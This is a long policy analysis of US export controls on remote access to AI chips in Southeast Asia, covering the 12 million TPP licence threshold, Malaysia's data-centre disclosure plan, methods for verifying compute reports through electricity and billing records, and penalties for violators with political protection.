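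The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman think it is reasonable to assume that the term covers anything over 12 million TPP. WilmerHale add that BIS has not identified which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that continues without a licence may be breaking the law, or may only be risking the "future export restrictions" that BIS threatens.

Applying also carries a risk, because an operator with one dominant Chinese tenant would be giving BIS evidence of a possible past violation. The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies, section 744.23, covers chips that are "for" such a company. BIS now says that this always included chips whose main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power, was such a company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past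 deployments contestable, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before volunteering anything. BIS could have offered an amnesty to operators that came forward before the deadline, but without one, those with the most to disclose have a reason to keep quiet.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips needed to pass the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

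That is 95 eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200 chips are enough, or four racks of Nvidia's GB300 with 72 chips each. Four such racks draw a little over half a megawatt. BIS guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a tenant could now need a licence while using about a twentieth of that power. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure.

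The threshold is low, but TPP measures how fast chips work, not how long a tenant keeps them. A company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays under the threshold and gets about 6.6 million chip-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A tenant under the threshold would therefore have enough computing power to train V3 twice in a year. The leading models of 2026 presumably need far more, so the limit still matters for them.

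Much depends on how BIS adds up chips that a user spreads over several sites or accounts. In each of the cases below, Chinese-owned companies can use 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP.

| Arrangement | Is it over the threshold? |
|---|---|
| One tenant has all 800 chips at one site | Yes |
| One tenant has 400 chips at each of two linked sites | Yes |
| One tenant has 400 chips at each of two unlinked sites | Apparently not, since each site provides only 6.3 million TPP |
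| Four customers have 200 chips each, and all act for one Chinese company | Yes, but the operator sees four small accounts |
| Four unrelated Chinese companies have 200 chips each at one site | Unclear |

Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The connection can be purely digital, so sites in two countries may count as one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves the last case in the table unresolved. The text refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests adding their access together, as a cautious operator would.

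Each test catches some arrangements that the other misses. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s uses only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but it uses 60 percent of the site's total, so section 744.23 applies on BIS's reading. If the company instead rents 40,000 of 100,000 chips, its share is below half, but the amount is more than 50 times the new threshold.

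### What the operator knows about its tenants

All of these calculations depend on knowing who the tenants are. Under the older rules on knowledge, a supplier with no information about a data centre's customers was fairly safe legally. Under section 744.24, it must be able to produce the data centre's customer checks, including who owns and controls each customer. National Law Review reports that, according to the preamble, this should stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the data centre will not or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

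A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing that switching to a restricted use later would require one, and keep a record of the warning. This makes it harder for an operator that takes on a Chinese tenant a year later to claim it wasn't told.

The presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule for a host state with weak institutions, because it makes the party that wants the chips produce the evidence, and no local official can block it by doing nothing. But it works mainly on new shipments. An operator whose data center is already full and who wants no more chips for two years can refuse to answer and lose little except access to spare parts.

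A data centre's landlord, server operator and user may also be separate companies. At the Johor site where Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba, YTL was the landlord and Speedmatrix had the servers. The rule applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, as WilmerHale explains, so Speedmatrix would need the licence and YTL probably would not. The 17,544 GB300 chips that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed in November 2025 have a combined TPP of about 947 million, or 79 times the threshold.

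A landlord like YTL often has more to lose from a scandal than its tenant does, because its buildings can't leave the country and its shares are publicly traded. Suppliers could take advantage of this by refusing to ship until the landlord states in writing what it knows about the tenant and agrees to admit an auditor.

Confidentiality clauses are another obstacle. Operators sell capacity under long contracts, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information BIS expects. An operator may have promised not to reveal its customers, who may have promised the same to theirs. The presumption gives all parties a reason to renegotiate, since an operator that can't disclose its tenants can't easily buy chips. But a host government could still forbid the disclosure by passing a secrecy law.

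Politically connected resellers are harder to deal with. Suppose that a reseller owned by the energy minister's cousin rents 5,000 chips from an operator at $2 an hour each and falsely describes its clients as local universities and start-ups. If the operator asks who the clients are, it risks losing about $88 million a year in rent, and possibly its electricity supply, so it will probably file the client list without questioning it. The supplier then receives a complete set of customer checks in which only the client list is false, and BIS has no refusal on which to base a presumption.

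BIS would need evidence from outside the reseller's files. Bank records might show that one company in China pays for everything, as Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed suggested. An operator can also see how its machines are being used without reading anyone's data. Hundreds of small clients would start and stop at different times, whereas a large training run can keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks. Such sustained use doesn't identify the user, who could be a local company training its own model, but it gives an auditor good reason to call the universities.

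The rule also lets BIS tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for specified items or destinations. BIS could use this power to stop deliveries to a suspicious site without waiting for the host state's police. But BIS does not normally publish these letters, so outsiders might never find out if it sent one to an unknown operator in Thailand and none to one with ties to the White House.

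### Access through a developer's service

The American government has mostly left control of access to models to their developers. Most people use an advanced model by sending text to the developer's computers and receiving an answer, without ever receiving the model's weights. The developer sees the account, the payment and the traffic, and can close the account in minutes. It can do this without help from the host state, even if a minister objects.

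American developers already restrict access to their services. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses in China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's restriction is similar to the Affiliates Rule that BIS suspended, but Anthropic could apply it without waiting for a trade truce to end.

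These are company policies, so the companies can relax them when sales are poor. They also depend on the developer knowing its customers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer can detect such campaigns from its own records, which is an advantage over a customs officer, but it can't take back the answers it has already sold.

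### Closed weights and the control that BIS repealed

A company that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, alter it and copy it, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Weights are so easy to carry or send that border checks are almost useless against them.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the unpublished weights of advanced AI models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed this control, which BIS had never enforced.

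The repeal matters less for sales to China than for weights that a developer copies to a foreign data centre to serve nearby customers. A developer that earns money from a secret model already has reasons not to hand it over to China. When weights are copied abroad, a licence requirement would have let BIS ask who guards the data centre and whom the guards answer to. Now the developer decides whether those arrangements are acceptable, and it may be negotiating with the host government for land and electricity.

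The rule on remote access still gives some control over models. Section 744.24 can cover a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company that supplies models to Chinese firms, even if no Chinese firm rents a chip. The administration that abolished the control on model weights has thus kept a partial substitute, but it would not cover the same model service run on chips in the United States.

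### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

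The draft distinguishes between offering a model as a service and handing over its weights, which makes sense for enforcement. A Chinese developer that offers only a service can cut off a foreign user, but once it has installed the model in a data centre in Jakarta, it has to trust the operator. Beijing can also apply the rule to companies at home before anything leaves the country, so it doesn't need Indonesia's help. It is unclear whether Beijing would refuse a licence to a well-connected national champion, since the rule is still a draft and has no enforcement record.

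### What freely downloadable models leave to enforce

Neither government tries to recall weights that a developer has already published. Thousands of people may have copies, and they can make more without a licence from the developer. The American control never covered published weights. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. An American control on published weights would also miss many of the strongest ones, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they are Chinese.

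The remaining option is to control the chips. An eight-chip H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the trillion-parameter model described above. A Chinese-owned tenant could rent 94 such servers and remain under the 12 million TPP threshold. The rule therefore does not keep a published model from a small user. It can limit how many people a company serves with the model at once and how much further it trains the model. Companies that host published models can also refuse customers, but a refused customer can go to another host or download the file.

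### Whether to leave renting open

Some people would rather let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Their best argument is that inspectors can visit the building where a rented chip is kept and the owner can switch it off, while a smuggled chip in Shanghai is permanently out of reach. National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently serve Chinese customers from abroad legally. Now that renting needs a licence, some of those customers may turn to smugglers, and others to Chinese chipmakers, which would use the revenue to improve their products. Host states would also lose business. If about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity really serves the Chinese market, a strict rule would hurt many operators that have never hidden servers from inspectors.

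Being able to switch off rented chips remotely helps little if nobody does it in time. A tenant can train a model in three months and download the weights in an afternoon, and turning off the chips afterwards doesn't recover them. Renting also did not make Chinese users visible, since Malaysian data centres did not have to disclose them.

The value of a strict rule on renting chips depends largely on how many tenants would switch to smuggled ones. If, for example, the rule ends the rental of 100,000 chips and the former tenants smuggle in 20,000, they lose 80 percent of their computing power, but the US government loses any prospect of controlling the rest. If customs officers are easy to bribe and the tenants can replace 80,000 chips, the rule achieves very little and enriches smugglers. A strict rule is therefore worth more where border checks and location checks already work.

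Case-by-case licensing is a middle option, under which BIS could approve named tenants for a fixed number of chips if the operator keeps account and payment records and lets an outside auditor read them. Operators would keep much of their income, and BIS would get the customer lists it has lacked. Tenants that refused to be named would lose their computing capacity, and BIS would at least know which companies to watch for in smuggling cases.

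## Getting compute reports that can be trusted

If BIS licensed named tenants one by one, it would rely on what operators report about their own chips and customers. Companies can file three kinds of report. A holdings report lists the AI chips a company has and where they are. A customer report names the people and companies who use the chips and how much capacity each gets. A training report gives the total computation used to train one model.

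Different companies hold the information that goes into a compute report. A data center's landlord can count racks, the cloud company that runs the servers knows who pays for them, and the developer knows how long a training run lasted.

### What existing laws require

Of all compute reports, those on training have the most legal backing. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, $10^{25}$ operations in training. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, use $10^{26}$ operations to decide which models they cover. Those two state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, not to file a running count of computation. None of the three laws requires a data centre in Malaysia to list its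 chips.

The November 2026 rule comes closer to a holdings report, but only for US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They need no licence if BIS gets monthly reports. According to Katten, the exporter files these reports, not the company that uses the chips. National Law Review says each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That list does not include serial numbers. Each report also describes a delivery, so BIS might learn that 5,000 chips went to Johor in December but not whether they were still there in June.

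These reports may soon cover a larger share of the market. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand in Malaysia to favour American cloud companies and operators without Chinese links. More chips would then arrive without a licence application, and the monthly report would be BIS's main record of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once required better reporting. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the data-centre Validated End-User programme. According to Avellar and Grunewald, members had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year until the November rule abolished the programme.

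Washington can also make reporting a condition of individual export licences. The administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it announced chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). But a reporting condition in a licence can end when a company no longer needs the licence, and the approved Emirati companies no longer need one.

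Host states have done less. Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet the bill's thresholds for major operators, one of which is 10 megawatts of electrical capacity. Licensees will have to report security incidents and outages and meet efficiency standards, according to the newspaper's *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*. Neither article mentions a duty to list AI chips or name the people renting them. In Malaysia, a data centre that loses its servers in a flood does not currently have to tell anyone, an example the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave in Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

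### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026 Johari, the trade minister, announced that a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI processors they import. The government would also record where each site is, who operates it and who its largest cloud customers are. It would keep monitoring sites after approving them. It had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were running.

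Within two weeks the plan had narrowed. The Straits Times reported on 24 November that Johari said the duty would apply only to processors under American export controls. His ministry had no details yet about the operators' customers in China and would collect that information "on an ongoing basis". The Digital Ministry, which is drafting the bill, expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Operators with large Chinese tenants must have an American licence by 17 February, so some of them will probably describe their customers to BIS before any Malaysian law requires it.

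One could reasonably favor the narrower duty because it means fewer forms and leaves out ordinary graphics cards and Chinese processors, which Washington has no say over. But the coverage of a Malaysian law would then change whenever BIS changed its list, which would be odd for a government that declines to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Each operator would also have to work out which of its chips are on the list, and an operator that deliberately left some out could claim it was a mistake.

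An operator could truthfully report importing 10,000 processors in March and have none left by August, so the ministry needs the number on site at a fixed date, with serial numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

The customer data is missing for fairly innocent reasons. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that nobody had previously required operators to disclose it and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He wants the government to set up a secure reporting channel first.

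Johari has also offered to confirm chip locations for the Americans, saying they "can always check with the government" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). But until his ministry knows who is importing the chips, it would mostly be repeating what the operator had told it.

### AI policies without agencies

Malaysia would be adding a reporting duty to a government that at least has working ministries and a customs service that makes seizures. Other governments have adopted AI policies before creating anyone to apply them. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, describe four cases:

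| Country | What the government adopted | What was missing in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | A 2026 policy proposing seven regulatory bodies | Specialist staff; the data authority will probably start with a dozen officials borrowed from another office |
| Ghana | A strategy launched in 2023, which the cabinet approved in February 2026 | The promised Responsible AI Office |
| Rwanda | A 2023 policy with an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years | A working Responsible AI Office; the government had raised $1.2 million as of 2023 |
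| Indonesia | A 2020 strategy | The promised AI Ethics Council |

Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, wrote their article as an opinion piece. Most of the documents it covers are strategies rather than binding laws, and it does not discuss chip reporting. It is therefore better evidence that governments fail to set up the offices they promise than that companies ignore a duty to report. Chowdhury and Das attribute the gap to structure rather than political will. This explanation fits Rwanda's shortage of money but is less convincing for Ghana, where the cabinet took more than two years to approve a document that already existed. Rich governments are late too. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated their enforcement bodies for the AI Act by the August 2025 deadline.

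Nigerian lawyers describe similar problems. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, invited about 400 lawyers in a WhatsApp group to answer questions about AI regulation, and 27 did. Seven others joined a group discussion. Respondents complained of weak enforcement, frequent data leaks and regulators who don't know how the technology works. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one wrote. The sample is small and self-selected, and it records opinions rather than enforcement results. The paper also mentions that a large Nigerian bank was fined hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 for breaking the data-protection law, so the country can enforce at least one technical statute against a large company.

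Chowdhury and Das recommend starting with one well-funded regulator and two or three sectors. Compute reporting suits that advice well because few companies would have to file. If Malaysia's 55 operating data centres each reported monthly, the government would receive 660 returns a year. A dozen officials, the number expected in Bangladesh, would each read fewer than five a month. They would need to understand servers and electricity bills, but they wouldn't have to judge whether an algorithm is fair.

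### Who gains from a false report

Operators can have reasons to lie in either direction, and a check that catches one lie may miss the opposite one.

| False statement | Possible motive | Records that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The site has fewer chips than it really has | Avoiding a licence, a fee or attention | Supplier's deliveries, import declarations, high electricity use |
| The site has more chips than it really has | Hiding that some have left the country | Low electricity use, failed serial-number or location checks |
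| A customer is missing or has a false name | Avoiding a licence or keeping a contract secret | Bills, bank payments, computing time that no listed customer bought |
| A training run used less computation | Staying below a legal threshold | The cloud company's logs |

One company may tell several of these lies at once. For example, an operator might send half its chips abroad and rent the rest to a tenant, then report that it still has all the chips and leave out the tenant.

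Officials who receive the reports can also misuse them. They could sell an operator's customer list to a rival, or tell a thief which building holds $400 million of processors. An inspector who finds a wrong digit in a serial number can offer to overlook it for a bribe. Officials may also lose data by accident. Indonesia's National Data Centre suffered a major breach in 2024, and an operator there could fairly cite it when the government asks for its client list. Honest companies that expect a leak will report as little as they can, which will make their reports harder to distinguish from those of companies with something to hide.

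A ministry may also collect reports mainly to show them to Washington, much as governments copy laws for appearance. Counting corrections rather than reports might reveal this, because even honest operators make mistakes on forms. If operators filed 660 reports in a year and the ministry didn't query any of them, probably nobody read them.

### Comparing a report with other people's records

The simplest check uses arithmetic. The number of chips at a site at the end of a year should be

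$$\text{chips at the start} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{chips scrapped}$$

Suppose a site reports 8,000 chips in January, receives 2,600 during the year and gets permits to send 300 abroad. If about 45 fail and nobody replaces them, the site should have roughly 10,255 in December. If it reports 9,500, about 750 chips are unaccounted for.

Someone other than the operator can supply each figure. Suppliers and customs know about arrivals, the permit office knows about lawful departures, and the manufacturer sees chips that come back under warranty. These sources make mistakes too, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. Matching serial numbers is more reliable than matching totals, and it also shows when two sites claim the same chip.

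But a smuggler's figures would balance if he reported the missing chips as still in the building. To catch that, the ministry needs evidence that the chips are there and running, and the cheapest source is the electricity meter.

### Ten thousand chips on 5 megawatts

Nvidia's H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. The other parts of the server, such as its processors, memory and fans, bring the total to roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 30 percent. A site that reports 10,000 H100s should therefore draw, at full load,

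$$10{,}000 \times 1.3 \text{ kW} \times 1.3 \approx 17 \text{ MW}$$

If the meter shows a steady 5 megawatts, the site is using about as much power as 3,000 busy chips would. Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to work out an exact chip count from power use alone, because server designs and cooling differ and chips seldom draw their full rated power. That is right, but these factors vary within limits. Even with no cooling, 10,000 chips at full load would need 13 megawatts. With cooling, they would draw about 10 megawatts at 60 percent of full load.

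Several explanations other than diversion could account for a gap this large:

- The chips are still in boxes, perhaps because the hall isn't finished. An inspector can go and look at the boxes, and should test some of what is inside.
- The chips are installed but idle. If an idle server draws a quarter of its full power, 10,000 idle chips would use 4.2 megawatts, and a reading of 5 would mean that about 6 percent of them were working. This could happen after a large tenant leaves. Few owners would let it go on for months, since the chips cost about $400 million.
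- The meter covers only part of the site. There may be a second grid connection or a generator.
- The return is wrong. The operator may have counted chips that it has ordered but not received, or the landlord and the tenant may both have reported the same ones.

The ministry can test each explanation in a few days. A site with an innocent explanation should be able to produce a delivery note, a cancelled contract or a second electricity bill.

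Meters can't reliably detect small losses of chips. If 500 of the 10,000 chips disappeared, the load would fall by about 0.85 megawatts, or 5 percent, and a change in the weather or the workload could hide the drop. Inspectors would do better to check a sample of serial numbers.

The check also depends on which electricity figure operators report. Tom's Hardware presumes that Malaysia wants the equipment's rated consumption, which would be worthless for this check because an operator could calculate it from the same false list of chips. A site's reserved grid capacity is little more useful. Planned projects in Malaysia have secured 12.3 gigawatts of supply, nearly nine times the country's data-centre capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts. Johari wants to bill operators for power they reserve but don't use, which should make reservations more realistic. The ministry still needs the metered load,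 preferably hour by hour and directly from the electricity company.

Two current plans would weaken the comparison. Malaysiakini reports that Gobind said the government had begun discussing whether data-centre companies could build their own energy supply. The electricity company would then have no independent reading of their power use. And if operators report only chips under American export controls, the ministry won't know how much of the load comes from everything else. A site could lose thousands of Nvidia chips, replace them with undeclared Chinese ones and still have a normal electricity bill.

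### Auditing rented capacity

Finding out whether an operator has told the truth about its customers requires its own business records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that measure how much computation a cloud company provides to each customer. The company would collect the logs showing which machines it assigned to whom, along with its bills and, where available, readings of power use. For each customer it would then calculate

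$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer actually gets. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation performs about

$$989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \times 1{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a little under a third of the EU's threshold for notification. If the cloud company can't measure utilisation, it may use a standard assumption. Changing that assumption from 40 to 50 percent raises the answer by a quarter, so an audit could put a large training run on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

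Auditors need a different figure for the November rule, because its TPP limit does not depend on time. A tenant with 757 H100s, just under the limit, would take nearly 13 months to reach $10^{25}$ operations at 40 percent utilisation. An auditor checking a licence should therefore look for the largest number of chips a customer had at one time, while an auditor checking a training report should add up the compute used over the whole period. Both can use the same logs.

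Avellar and Grunewald would also compare the customers' totals with all the chip-hours the company billed, which can expose a customer missing from the list. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If it draws close to 17 megawatts all month but the listed customers bought only 4 million chip-hours, someone else used much of the rest. That may have been the operator itself, which can then say what it was computing.

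A customer can still split its work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and would limit them to large customers in risky places. A landlord has no usage logs, so the duty must fall on the company that runs the servers. Logs can also be false, so the auditor should compare them with the electricity company's readings and with records of the bank accounts used to pay the bills, because the operator produces neither.

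### Designing a report that is hard to bury or leak

If operators report only to the trade ministry, one official can suppress a suspicious report. Sending reports to several offices makes that harder but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose three offices receive each report, and each has an even chance of ignoring a suspicious one. If they act independently, the chance that all three ignore it is 12.5 percent. If they all answer to one patron, it stays at 50 percent. If each office also has a 10 percent chance of leaking its files in a given year, keeping three copies raises the chance of a leak from 10 to 27 percent, even when the offices share a patron. Operators should therefore report the number and serial numbers of their chips separately from their customers' names. The chip data could go to the trade ministry, customs, the energy regulator and BIS, while far fewer people see the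 names.

Operators could even keep the customers' names themselves. Each month the operator would run its full customer register, together with a secret random number, through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code, and file only the code. Nobody can work out the names from the code, but changing a single entry in the register would produce a different one. If an auditor later demands the register for March, the operator has to produce the version it had at the time. This keeps the names from corrupt clerks and stops companies from rewriting their records after a scandal. The original register could still be false, and the government still has to decide who can demand it. Requiring two offices to agree, and recording every request, would make it harder for someone to use a request to find out who a rival's customers are. But if one of the offices is friendly with the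 operator, it could block every request, so an operator whose site fails its electricity or serial-number check should have to hand over the register automatically.

Random audits would give operators a reason to get the register right the first time. If a public lottery picked five of Malaysia's 55 operating sites each month, each site would have a 68 percent chance of at least one visit in a year. Aarne and Grunewald estimated that checking chips would cost $3,000 per inspection, so 60 visits a year would cost $180,000, plus the cost of reading customer records. As in the Gujarat experiment, someone other than the operators should choose and pay the auditors.

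If an operator can be penalised for what it reports, such as a large Chinese tenant or chips with doubtful papers, an honest return incriminates it. Malaysia could instead make the false statement the offence. A prosecutor would need to show, for example, that a chip the operator listed in Johor on 1 March wasn't there and that the operator knew it, but wouldn't have to trace the chip to Shanghai or apply an American rule. Singapore has used the same approach in its fraud cases over servers. Its new data-centre law offers a benchmark for fines, with a maximum of S$1 million or 10 percent of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, for failures that include not reporting incidents.

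Malaysia can promise leniency only under its own law, so an operator that reports honestly might still lose its chip supply if BIS sees the report. If BIS offered an amnesty for past rentals, it would forgive some real violations in exchange for a list of customers that neither government has now. That seems worthwhile if BIS reviews the list, but it has left end-use checks unfinished before, so it might not.

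BIS can require compute reports without waiting for Malaysia's bill. Since 19 November, most non-American buyers there have needed a licence, and BIS can attach conditions to those licences, as it did when it required customer checks for sales to China. It could require every new licensee to report serial numbers and metered electricity use each month. Those reports would go to Washington, so Johari's ministry would still need a copy.

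## Punishing violators who have political protection

A ministry that catches an operator filing a false compute report still depends on prosecutors to bring charges, and the host state's prosecutors may never do so if the operator's owner is the minister's business partner. However, the US government can impose most of its own penalties without the host state's help.

| Response, roughly from mildest to most severe | Who decides | Can a patron in the host state block it? |
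|---|---|---|
| Request for evidence | The host state's police or ministry | Yes, by delaying or losing it |
| Refusal of further supply | Chip designer, server builder or BIS | No, but the violator can buy through another company |
| Fine | BIS | No, but BIS may be unable to collect it |
| Entity List | A committee of US departments | Only by getting Washington to hold back |
| Prosecution and extradition | US prosecutors, then the host state's courts and government | Not the charges, but often the extradition |
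| Reward for an informant | A US agency | Not the payment, but he can punish the informant |
| Licence requirement for a whole country | The Commerce Department | Only through diplomacy |
| Trade penalties | The US president or Congress | Only through diplomacy |

### Requests, fines and blacklists

Requesting evidence takes the least effort of any response and is the easiest to ignore, but a formal, dated request can still be useful because it makes a later refusal visible. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that the United States had sent no such request about Speedmatrix. Washington could have removed that excuse by sending one. Investigators also lose time when they don't know about each other's work. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that her country began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was interested too,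 according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

A supplier can refuse further sales within hours, without approval from any minister in the host state, but this penalty works only if the supplier enforces it. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that Nvidia at times flouted its own block list, which included Megaspeed.

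The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its own fines and can impose them on foreign companies. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Robert Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million for shipping about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. Bosch had reason to pay because it has a large business to protect, but a front company in Johor with a rented office can close instead.

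The Entity List works against companies that will never pay a fine, and BIS can add them without proving a crime. But while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the owners can set up a new subsidiary and trade through it until BIS notices and lists it too.

### Extradition and rewards for informants

American prosecutors can charge a businessman in Malaysia regardless of his political connections, but they can't try him unless he travels abroad or his government hands him over. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which can block extradition where re-exporting chips breaks no local law. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging fraud or false customs declarations instead. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but not with Indonesia. Even under a treaty, a minister often makes the final decision.

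In 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States to face money-laundering charges connected to sanctions, and North Korea broke off relations with Malaysia in response. But Mun was protected by the North Korean government, not by members of Malaysia's cabinet.

A host state can also prosecute smugglers itself. The Business Times reports that in August Taiwanese authorities charged a group, including an Nvidia employee, with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle large Nvidia systems into China.

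Rewards for informants make the other penalties more likely to be imposed. A patron can silence an inspector's superiors, but a warehouse worker, a bookkeeper or the broker's former partner may also know where the servers went. Singapore's fraud case over servers began with an unpaid, anonymous tip, but paying for tips probably produces more of them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in American health care, where the law offers them a share of the money recovered, and 14 percent in other industries. The number of cases was small, and health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

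The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would create a reward programme at BIS that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information produces. Several export-control bills have gained momentum since the Megaspeed scandal, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. But any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

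An informant promised ten percent of a $252 million fine would receive about $25 million, far more than a warehouse manager would get for keeping quiet, but would receive nothing if the fine fell on a shell company that never paid it. BIS would have to pay informants about such companies from a general fund, perhaps at a fixed rate for each chip they help to locate. It would also have to protect informants, because a patron who can't stop a payment in Washington can still have them dismissed or charged with revealing official secrets. BIS should therefore accept anonymous tips through a lawyer, and a visa may be worth as much to some informants as the money.

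### How likely punishment has to be

Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods it had illegally exported, which was the legal maximum for a large transaction.

Suppose that diversion earns a share $g$ of the goods' value, that the fine is $f$ times their value, and that the chance of paying it is $p$. A smuggler who cares only about money stops when

$$p \times f > g$$

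If diversion earns 50 percent and the fine is twice the value, the chance of punishment, $p$, has to exceed $0.5 / 2$, or 25 percent, to deter it. If $p$ is only 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed $0.5 / 0.1$, or five times the value, which the law doesn't allow.

Epoch AI's lower estimate of the resale price is 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, a gain of 50 percent. At its higher estimate, twice the manufacturer's price, the chance of punishment has to exceed 50 percent to deter smuggling. Epoch's central guess is that outsiders detect about 25 percent of smuggling, and many detected cases never lead to a penalty.

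Losing the goods or future supply matters considerably to a smuggler. If his chips are seized before he sells them, he loses what he paid and the profit he would have made.

| What a violator loses when punished | Chance of punishment needed to deter, if diversion earns 50 percent |
|---|---|
| The goods only | 33 percent |
| A fine of twice the value | 25 percent |
| The fine, and future business worth as much as the goods | 17 percent |
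| The fine and the goods | 14 percent |
| The fine, the goods and the future business | 11 percent |

At a 10 percent chance of punishment, even the last combination is slightly too weak to deter a violation. But future business can be worth much more than one shipment. If a data-centre company's lawful trade is worth ten times the shipment, a fine and the loss of that trade will deter it once the chance of punishment reaches about 4 percent, though this won't work on a company formed last month, which has no such trade to lose.

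Suppose investigators would punish 40 percent of diversions, enough to deter smuggling, but a patron blocks three of every four cases. The chance of punishment falls to 10 percent, and the expected fine falls to 20 percent of the goods' value. On a $100 million order, the smuggler now expects to clear $30 million after the fine, which is also the most he could afford to pay the patron. Doubling the fine, if Congress allowed it, would still leave him an expected profit of $10 million. With the original fine, getting half of the blocked cases to court would eliminate the expected profit.

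The calculation leaves out prison, which matters a good deal to executives. American law allows up to 20 years for a wilful violation. But research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does, so a long sentence that a patron can prevent may not deter many of them.

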